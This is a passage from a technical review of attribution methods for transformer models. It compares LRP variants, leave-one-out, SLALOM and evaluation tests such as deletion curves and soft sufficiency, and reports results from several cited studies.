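The softmax creates a similar problem. Take the earlier attention example, with logits of ln 3 and 0, and add 1 to both. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so the weights and the output of 2.5 stay the same. But the AttnLRP rule multiplies each logit by a gradient, here 0.5625 for the first and −0.5625 for the second, so the relevance changes with the logit's value:

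| Added to both logits | Logits | Attention weights | Relevance of the logits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.62, 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.10, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.18, −0.56 | 0.62 |
| −ln 3 | 0, −1.10 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0.62 | 0.62 |

In the last row, all the relevance has moved to the other token. The two gradients cancel, so the sum never changes and again can't be used to detect the problem.

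Whether the shift affects the token scores depends on its source. In a model like BERT, a bias in the key projection adds the same amount to every logit at a given position. The extra relevance then goes to the bias, and the token scores stay the same. A shift from a component that all the token vectors share does change the token scores. CP-LRP avoids the problem because it passes no relevance through the softmax.

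Removing a whole token also changes the attention weights. If we remove the first token in the example, all the attention goes to the second and the output falls from 2.5 to −2. If we remove the second, all the attention goes to the first and the output rises to 4. The LOO scores are therefore 4.5 and −1.5. CP-LRP's scores of 3 and −0.5 have the right signs but are too small in magnitude.

### Agreement with LOO in BERT

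To see which LRP variant comes closer to LOO in a trained transformer, You and colleagues used two versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, trained to classify the film reviews in SST and IMDB. They computed LOO by masking one token at a time and recording the change in the predicted class's logit. They also ran a test that removed tokens in both orders of relevance, like the 2024 comparison. The removal score in the table is the difference between the two results, and a higher score is better.

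| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out (LOO) much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two were almost level on IMDB. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on insertion and deletion tests. Their results show this only on SST, where the gap was 0.04, and CP-LRP was ahead on IMDB. Even on SST, AttnLRP did better only when the most relevant tokens went first, while CP-LRP did better when the least relevant went first.

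You et al. then switched only some layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching the first five layers raised the correlation with LOO only from 0.22 to 0.26, while switching the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from switching all twelve. Of the layers switched alone, the tenth raised it most, to 0.32. They conclude that the softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and later layers.

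The IMDB results support this much less. The correlation peaked at 0.30, when the first seven, eight or nine layers were switched. Switching only the last two lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20, although the removal score improved from 6.36 to 6.67. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the softmax, because CP-LRP drops the half rule for weights and values at the same time.

On SST, a mixed version with AttnLRP in the first layer and CP-LRP in the other eleven did better than either method alone. Its removal score was 0.98, and its correlation with LOO was still 0.52. Switching the first layer to CP-LRP as well lowered the removal score to 0.79. Since changing a single layer can make this much difference, the 0.04 gap between the pure methods is weak evidence that either is better.

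### Whether LOO should be the reference

LOO's ranking got a lower removal score than both LRP variants on both datasets, and less than half their scores on IMDB. Part of the IMDB gap arises because the test removed tokens in blocks of 16, while LOO measures the effect of removing one. But LOO can also do badly when a test removes tokens one at a time, because it may place words that can stand in for each other, like "superb" and "excellent" in the earlier example, late in the removal order.

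The two tests can therefore disagree without contradicting each other. LOO is the right reference for whether a score predicts the effect of removing one token while the rest of the text stays in place. To test claims about several tokens together, we would instead have to remove them as a group and compare the resulting change with the prediction from their scores.

Masking a token gives the model an unusual input, as You and colleagues acknowledge, and their transformer results come only from BERT. A correlation of 0.25 is still a good reason not to read LRP scores as the effects of removing single tokens from BERT's input, but it does not rule out other uses, such as choosing which tokens to examine first.

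### Relevance that goes to positions

Transformers need extra information about word order, because attention by itself treats the text as an unordered set. Some models add a learned position vector Pᵢ to each token embedding Eᵢ, while others use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to these positional encodings.

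With learned position vectors, the first layer receives Eᵢ + Pᵢ. The epsilon rule assigns part of the relevance to Pᵢ, so the scores no longer add up to the output if a method reports only the part for Eᵢ. Bakish and colleagues measured the positional share in three sizes of DeiT, a transformer that classifies images. This share was 16.75% of the total relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. These figures depend on the relevance rules and do not measure how much the output would change if someone rearranged the parts of the image.

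Leaving out this share is a mistake only if we want to know about positions. Bakish and colleagues argue that the omission makes explanations unfaithful, using a small attention model whose output depends only on position. Standard LRP gives every token in this model a score of zero, which is correct for the words because they have no effect on the output. The model also has no softmax. With one, the attention weights would sum to one, and since all the value vectors are equal, the output would not depend on position either.

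The proposed fix, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its position. When position vectors are learned, it keeps the share of relevance that the epsilon rule assigns to the position vector Pᵢ.

For rotary encoding, the method passes relevance from the queries and keys to the rotation matrices and records it separately in every layer. It then adds the positive relevance of each token and its positions to get one score per token. This last step drops negative relevance, so the final scores need not add up to the output, although the method was motivated by the problem of lost relevance.

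Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on a LLaMa 2-7b model trained to classify IMDB reviews. They added tokens in order of relevance in a generation test and removed them in a pruning test. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's output, where higher is better, and the squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Generation, area | Generation, error | Pruning, area | Pruning, error |
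|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without the layer-by-layer positive sums | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

PA-LRP reduced the error by 14.5% in the generation test and by about 3% in the pruning test. However, the version in the last row did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. The gain therefore depended both on including positions and on how PA-LRP combined the scores.

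Results on other models were mixed. On LLaMa 3-8b, PA-LRP reduced the error by about 8% for multiple-choice questions and 3% for next-token prediction. For Tiny-LLaMa, Bakish and colleagues report a 51.41% reduction in the generation test, but that figure is for positional relevance alone. The full method achieved a 39% reduction, and its error in the pruning test was slightly higher than AttnLRP's. On the DeiT models, PA-LRP did better in every test that removed the least relevant image patches first, but worse in half of those that removed the most relevant first.

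### What a complete attribution cannot tell

Suppose a method loses no relevance at all. Its scores may still fail to show whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, as two functions of a single input illustrate:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

g(x) = x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5)

The functions f and g both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of zero, completeness therefore requires x to have a score of 1 for either function at x = 2, even though increasing x slightly from that point raises f and lowers g.

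*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score its function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

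The theorem also makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of the input that we want to know about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Then, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. A user who sees only the score must allow for all of these models, so no test based on it can guarantee better results than random guessing:

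specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which the test correctly indicates that the behaviour is absent. Both are worst-case rates over all models in the class.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to it mattered much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on images.

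The theorem does not apply directly to LRP, which often fails to be complete. With the epsilon rule and the functions written as above, LRP gives x a score of +2 for f and −2 for g. The signs correctly show whether a small increase in x raises or lowers the output, but neither score equals the output of 1, because the biases absorb −1 and +3. In a transformer, LRP replaces some of the true derivatives, so even the signs may be wrong.

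Attribution is still useful in several ways. The scores in a complete attribution add up to the total difference between the model's output and its baseline output, gradients describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, and the methods work as intended on linear models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This can take a lot of compute. In their example with ten features, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs.

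Attributions can also help choose which alterations to try. The theorem does not settle whether one particular model's scores can predict its errors, since an operator can check those scores against known cases from that model instead of relying on a guarantee for every possible model.

### Why additive scores fail for attention

Ancona and colleagues showed that adding scores together reliably predicts the effect of removing several tokens only for linear models. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that, except in trivial cases, a simplified transformer cannot be additive, which would require each token to contribute a fixed amount whatever the other tokens are.

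The proof uses texts that repeat a single token. If the token appears k times, all the attention logits are equal, so each copy gets an attention weight of 1/k. The copies have the same value vector v, so the attention output is k · (1/k) · v = v, however large k is. The same holds in every later layer. But in an additive model, each extra copy would change the output by that token's weight. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

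The proof assumes a model without positional encodings and treats BERT's special classification token like any other. Real models usually have positional encodings and a distinct start token. With a start token, the repeated token's share of the attention grows with k. If the start token takes nearly all the attention, the contributions of the other tokens can become almost additive. Leemann and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that positional encodings would not help a network of realistic size.

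In tests on real models, a four-layer BERT gave "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same score of 2.5, "worst" −2.6 and "worst worst" −2.5. Because the second "perfect" added nothing, an additive model that matched these outputs would have to give "worst perfect" a score of −2.6, but BERT gave it 0.0. In another experiment, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 were trained on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule, but their outputs stayed almost constant when "perfect" was repeated. Such repetitive texts would have been very rare in training, although simpler ReLU networks handled them well.

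An attribution for one text does not have to describe the model on every other text. The trouble starts when we use its scores to predict what happens after several tokens are removed. Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s, and combines them as attention does:

F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The earlier attention step has exactly this form, with values 4 and −2 and importances ln 3 and 0. When the second token is removed, SLALOM correctly predicts an output of 4, while the CP-LRP scores predict 3. In tests that removed up to ten tokens from real reviews, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of LRP, the next-best method.

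SLALOM had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted it to the model's outputs after similar removals. It took 3.77 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.02 for LRP, which makes it less suitable for continuous monitoring.

A single score can be enough to rank tokens. In a test on IMDB that used only the order of the scores, LRP averaged 0.041 across three models, where lower is better. SHAP and the best version of SLALOM each averaged 0.032, and plain gradients averaged 0.537. An operator could therefore use LRP to select a few tokens for closer inspection, then remove them together and measure the effect directly.

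## Testing attributions by removing or changing inputs

Researchers often judge an attribution method by removing the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. The tests differ in how many tokens they remove, what they replace them with, and how they combine the changes into one score. These choices can determine which method scores best.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Let s(T) be the model's score for the chosen output when only the tokens in the set T remain, and let N be the full set of tokens. If Sₖ contains the k tokens with the highest attributions, a deletion curve plots

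Dₖ = s(N ∖ Sₖ)

for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores tokens in the same order:

Iₖ = s(Sₖ)

For this curve, a larger area is better. A related measure, AOPC, averages the drops s(N) − Dₖ instead of taking the area.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a four-token example that shows how much the choice of test matters. The model gives the full text a score of 20 and the shortened versions these scores:

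| Tokens kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| one token or none | 0 |

Suppose attribution A gives four tokens scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1, and attribution B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first, so it removes tokens in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for A and 2, 3, 1, 4 for B.

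| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 20 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Attribution B | 20 | 17 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 14 + 7 + 3 + 0 = 24 for A. A does better because removing token 1 causes an immediate 12-point drop, although B's curve is slightly lower after two removals.

The insertion test reverses the result. Restoring tokens in A's order gives scores of 0, 0, 1, 19 and 20, with an area of 30. B's order gives 0, 0, 7, 19 and 20, with an area of 36. Token 1 has a large effect on the score when all the other tokens are present, but tokens 1 and 2 alone add almost nothing.

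These curves are still in common use. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to models that reason in text about images, and measured how likely the model was to produce its original response after each removal. It compared eight methods on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When only parts of the image were ranked and removed, AttnLRP came second on both curves to the paper's own method, VTRACE. AttnLRP had an insertion area of 0.563 and a deletion area of 0.384, compared with 0.600 and 0.352 for VTRACE.

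### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Some explanations only name a set R of important tokens, without giving them scores. Two measures test such a set:

comprehensiveness = s(N) − s(N ∖ R)

sufficiency = s(N) − s(R)

High comprehensiveness means that the output depended on the tokens in R. Low sufficiency means that these tokens alone nearly reproduce the original score, so lower is better despite the name. For an attribution, R usually contains the top k tokens, so each measure uses a single point on the deletion or insertion curve.

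Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It changes the input x by a random perturbation I and compares the observed change in output with the change that the attribution φ predicts:

infidelity = E[(φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

E is the average over perturbations, and lower infidelity is better. If every perturbation removes one token, the predicted change is that token's score, so LOO has an infidelity of zero by definition. In the example, removing each token on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are A's scores.

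Now add attribution C, with scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3, and let R hold the top two tokens.

| Test | Better if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single removals | low | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Deletion area | low | **24** | 32 | 29 |
| Sufficiency | low | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Insertion area | high | 30 | **36** | 33 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 14 | 15 | **19** |

Each attribution wins at least one test, although the model, the input and the method of removal never change.

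### What to conclude when criteria conflict

Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. The example proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. Adding a token never lowers the score in the example, so the conflict does not depend on tokens that count against the output.

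Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, provide some evidence of how often deletion and insertion tests conflict in practice. They ran both tests on three classification datasets and measured how often the predicted class changed. With Llama 3.1 8B, Value Zeroing, which blanks out token representations one at a time, did best on deletion, while DeepLIFT, a backward-pass method, did best on insertion. With Mistral 7B, raw attention weights did best on deletion and plain gradients on insertion. The tests agreed better about poor explanations, with random scores last on insertion for both models and last or second to last on deletion.

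To explain such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues write every criterion in one form:

Faith(e) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω)

Here e is the explanation, ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison ω, and 𝒜 combines the assessments, usually by averaging. They impose four conditions:

- Choosing the comparisons may depend on the explanation, but must not involve further queries to the model.
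- The assessment may use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, and must use at least one of them.
- The combined result may depend only on the assessments and how often each occurs. If the assessments are single numbers, improving one must never lower the result.
- The explanation must affect the comparisons or the assessment.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some, including infidelity, test whether the scores predict or track changes in output. Others, including comprehensiveness and AOPC, test whether disturbing the highlighted tokens changes the output. Sufficiency and insertion test whether the highlighted tokens are enough to support the output.

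Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria measure different quantities. Averaging several criteria would therefore not converge on a "true" faithfulness score. The criteria differ because a heat-map does not define what highlighting means. A reader may take a highlighted word to be necessary for the output, sufficient for it, or just more important than the words around it.

They argue that the intended use should determine the choice, and illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants. A method from Wells Fargo uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among the factors, then lists those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilization together add 4 to the risk score but neither adds anything alone, while a late payment adds 3 and recent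 credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the risk score by 4. If the utilization figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Removing one factor at a time would solve this case, but it would miss both factors when either alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues' framework clarifies the choice, but they leave it open. The framework covers only tests that compare the outputs of a fixed model, so it excludes retraining and interventions on internal components.

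When results conflict, readers don't need to choose between criteria if one method wins on all those that matter for their use. If different methods win on different criteria, a claim that one is "more faithful" must specify the test, as in the earlier case where LRP variants beat LOO on removal curves but correlated poorly with it. Having several criteria also makes it easy to excuse a bad result by switching to another criterion afterwards, so researchers should choose the criterion before seeing the scores.

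### Inputs the model never saw

All of these tests assume that a change in the model's output reflects the information that was removed or changed in the input. But a model that predicts the next token is trained mostly on complete sentences. If we delete six words and the output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the unusual text that remains.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used Gemma-2b, a small language model, to test whether altered texts were out of distribution. They computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, and set a threshold at the 99th percentile. They counted any altered text above this threshold as out of distribution. About 1% of the original texts would also exceed it.

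Other language models, trained as editors, replaced tokens instead of deleting them. Each editor received a text with the highest-ranked tokens masked, along with a different target label, and filled the gaps with words that fit that label. The table gives the range of out-of-distribution shares across six attribution methods. AG-News contains news articles.

| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned Gemma, AG-News | Fine-tuned Gemma, SST-2 |
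|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 93–99.5% | 86–98% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 98–100% | 0.6–3.4% |
| Deleting the tokens | 20–84% | 12–75% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Blocking attention to the tokens | 63–81% | 51–79% | 0–0.1% |
| Editors | 0.7–10.9% | 4.5–7.8% | 0.4–2.4% |

For the instruction-tuned model, masking pushed most texts out of distribution, while most edited texts stayed in distribution, with typically about 5% falling outside it on AG-News. Deletion is also a problem because its effect varies widely with the method that chooses the tokens. On SST-2, deleting the tokens chosen by gradient norms put 20% of the texts out of distribution, but deleting those chosen by gradient × input put 84% out. A deletion test therefore evaluates some methods on more out-of-distribution texts than others, and a method could gain an advantage by selecting tokens whose removal produces odd text.

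The low figures for fine-tuned Gemma, which had further training on each classification task, are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them to mean that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to damaged inputs. But their measure relies on the model's own likelihoods, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language needed to detect unusual text. The figures may be low because missing words affect the model less, or because its likelihoods have become a poor measure of how unusual a text is.

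To test attributions, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked the 10% of tokens ranked highest by each method, used an editor model to fill the gaps, and checked whether Gemma changed its prediction. If it didn't, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. A better attribution should change the prediction with fewer tokens masked. With fine-tuned Gemma on SST-2 and the smallest editor, the average share of tokens masked was 33.5% for gradient norms, 40.5% for gradient × input, 44.6% for random selection and 45.7% for integrated gradients.

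The differences were smaller for instruction-tuned Gemma. With the same editor on SST-2, the best method needed 40.8% and random selection 44.8%. On AG-News, no method consistently beat random selection. Many attempts reached the 50% limit without changing the prediction, so the test could not separate the methods well. For this model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the methods, whereas the rankings from masking, deletion and blocked attention correlated poorly.

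Agreement between editors supports using them, but editors also change what the test measures. Deleting "superb" removes evidence for a positive review, while replacing it with "dreadful" also adds evidence for a negative one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may exploit a shortcut in the model. Their method is better suited to finding which words could change a decision than to measuring what each word contributed.

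### Training the model for missing tokens

Another solution is to change the model instead of the test. Madsen and colleagues, whose definition of faithfulness requires training to cover the altered inputs, built Steerling-8B, which is trained to restore masked tokens. For each training text, a noise level t between 0 and 1 sets the probability of masking each token, so the training texts range from fully intact to fully masked. Replacing a token with the mask token therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on.

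Any loss of performance from masked training is hard to separate from the effects of the model's other features. The company reports that Steerling-8B, after training on 1.2 trillion tokens and a further 150 billion in a second stage, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This result combines the effects of masked training, a smaller compute budget and an added module that divides predictions among human-readable concepts. Madsen and colleagues also report that this module takes up 4% of the parameters and carries a small penalty that does not grow with scale, but neither figure includes the effect of masked training.

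An operator who already has a next-token model could train a replacement from scratch, but this would take a lot of compute, and the attributions would explain the replacement rather than the existing model. Fine-tuning the existing model on masked text would take less compute, but could change the behaviour the operator wanted to explain.

Even when a model has been trained on masked inputs, masking a word measures the effect of hiding it, which can differ from the effect of leaving it out. If we mask "not" in "not good", the model can infer that a word is missing and consider candidates such as "not" and "very". Random masking during training will also rarely remove all the emotional words from a long review and leave everything else in place, as a deletion test might.

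The condition therefore seems too strict as a definition of faithfulness, since a model may respond sensibly to changes absent from its training data. It is more useful for interpreting evidence, because when the altered inputs are unlike the training data, a poor score may result as much from the test as from flaws in the attribution.

### Soft tests and the number of words kept

Soft tests try to reduce the damage by removing tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution. Scale the scores so that each aᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The test keeps the embedding xᵢ with probability aᵢ and otherwise replaces it with zeros:

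x′ᵢ = eᵢxᵢ, with eᵢ ~ Bernoulli(aᵢ)

It then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after, p and p′, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, p′) = (1/√2) · √(Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √p′ᵥ)²)

Let Δ_keep be this distance when the test keeps tokens with probability aᵢ, Δ_drop the distance when it keeps them with probability 1 − aᵢ, and Δ₀ the distance when it blanks out every token. Soft-NS is a soft form of sufficiency and Soft-NC a soft form of comprehensiveness:

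Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_drop / Δ₀

Higher values are better for both metrics. Huang and Chan found that the metrics are flawed because the average attribution score determines how much text is kept. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but Soft-NS keeps 2.4 tokens on average for the first and 1.62 for the second. The method with higher attribution scores is likely to do better because the model sees more of the text.

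The effect was large on IMDb with Llama 3.1 8B. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention scores.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

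Random scores came second of the eight methods in this test, ahead of every established one. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. In the four-token example, a power of 2 turns one method's scores into the other's, so the two would get identical results. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

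The correction changed the ranking of the methods on IMDb. Attention weights and Value Zeroing moved from the bottom two places to the top two, above Grad-ELLM, and random scores fell to last place.

The corrected Soft-NC still has problems. On SST-2, random scores came first for one of the two main models and second for the other. Averages across datasets can also be misleading. For one model, Soft-NC reached 2.4 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because blanking out part of the text changed the output more than blanking out all of it. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets for this model, but without BoolQ it would have been fourth. The test still feeds the model zero vectors, which Huang and Chan acknowledge may differ from anything in natural text.

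They also ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that removing a token affects the output mainly through the information it carried. This version could favour CP-LRP over AttnLRP simply because CP-LRP also holds these weights fixed. Huang and Chan did not include either variant.

### Choosing rules on the test measure

Many attribution methods have adjustable settings, such as γ in LRP's gamma rule or the number of layers to include. If researchers choose the settings that give their own method the best score on a test, and then use the same test to compare methods, their method gains an advantage.

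For example, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM by trying 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for each model and dataset and keeping the number that scored best on the same corrected soft tests they used to compare methods. They don't mention using a separate set of texts for this choice.

Part of the advantage is luck. If five settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.012 better than it is, on average. Grad-ELLM's lead on the average corrected Soft-NC was 0.003 for one of Huang and Chan's models. The actual errors may be smaller or correlated, but such a small lead is weak evidence after a search over five settings.

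Choosing settings on one set of inputs and comparing methods on another removes this luck. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a study that applied LRP to models of gene activity in cells, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) divided each of two datasets of about 61,000 cells into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They used the validation results to decide how to combine the model's internal vectors before training a simple classifier on them. Researchers could also use validation results to choose LRP rules.

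Testing on held-out cells or texts would not remove the whole advantage of tuning, however. If we choose LRP rules because they produce steep deletion curves on validation data, they will probably do so on test data too. This would show that the tuning carries over to new inputs, but not that LRP is more faithful by any other criterion. The comparison would also be unfair to methods that ran with default settings. A fair comparison would tune every method with similar effort and include a measure that nobody used to choose the settings.

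The single-cell study by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues offers one candidate for such a measure. It checked the genes with the highest relevance against known marker genes for each cell type, and LRP found the markers much better than a ranking by gene activity did. This check removes no genes from the input, so it doesn't give the model unfamiliar data. But as with the annotated answers in SQuAD, a low score would not prove that the explanation was wrong.

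A method can also use information from the test without searching over settings. VTRACE masks all the image tokens, all the text tokens and then both, and measures how much less likely the original response becomes each time. It uses these measurements to rescale the image scores relative to the text scores. The deletion test then measures the same likelihood after removing tokens. Using such measurements in an explanation is legitimate, since they measure the model's behaviour directly, as LOO does. But Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with AttnLRP scores that were not rescaled in this way.

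On MMStar, when image and text tokens were ranked together, VTRACE had an insertion area of 0.581 and AttnLRP had 0.529. Some of this gap may come from VTRACE's rescaling of the scores, and applying the same rescaling to AttnLRP would show how much. The rescaling doesn't affect the image-only test, because multiplying every image score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. VTRACE also led on that test.

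## Testing input attributions against a known answer

Researchers can also test an attribution on cases where they already know which tokens matter. The attribution should rank those tokens highest, and the test does not require removing any text. But it is hard to know what the model used, and the annotated answers in SQuAD could not establish this.

To know which inputs a model relies on, researchers have planted shortcuts and trained models to use them, chosen tasks in which grammar determines which words are evidence, and written prompts in which a single example determines the answer. A transformer with hand-written weights would leave less doubt, but it might have little in common with a trained one.

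### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from its training data but that fails on slightly different data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them at random places in copies of existing texts, and labelled each copy according to these tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. In the simplest version, a "zero" token means label 0 and a "one" token means label 1. In a harder version, these tokens determine the label only if a third new token also appears. In the last version, both tokens appear and the first one determines the label.

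Two checks show that a model relies on the shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, models trained with it were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance, so the rest of the text could not have revealed the label.

This shows that the model uses the shortcut, but not that the shortcut tokens outweigh every other token in each text. If a positive review contains a token that means "positive", the model might use both the token and the review's other words. Bastings and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

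They scored each method by precision, the share of a shortcut's k tokens that are among the k highest-ranked tokens. The table gives the range over three datasets and three shortcuts. The LSTM is an older, recurrent type of network. The gradient norm is the length of a token's derivative vector, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the text.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
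|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The gradient norm was clearly best for BERT, but averaging the coordinates of the derivative instead of taking its length lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. A method that found an easy shortcut could also still do poorly on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time in all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut required a second token beside the first.

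Precision may be unfair to signed methods when the shortcut has two tokens. If the "zero" token comes first, the later "one" token may still count against label 0, and a method that correctly gave it a negative score would put it at the bottom of the ranking. But this can't explain why gradient × input did so badly on BERT with single-token shortcuts. The study ran each experiment only once and did not test LRP.

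### Grammar as the answer key

Subject–verb agreement provides a test for unmodified models. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. For *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues built a set of almost 29,000 Wikipedia sentences for this test. Each sentence in the source data had one to four "attractors", nouns like "cabinet" that come between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number. They used a parser to identify the subject and included only correct predictions. The attribution target was the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form.

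The study compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with two gradient methods and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit splits the logit among the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. It holds the attention weights fixed and traces the attention outputs back to the tokens, but does not divide the MLP outputs further. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
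|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
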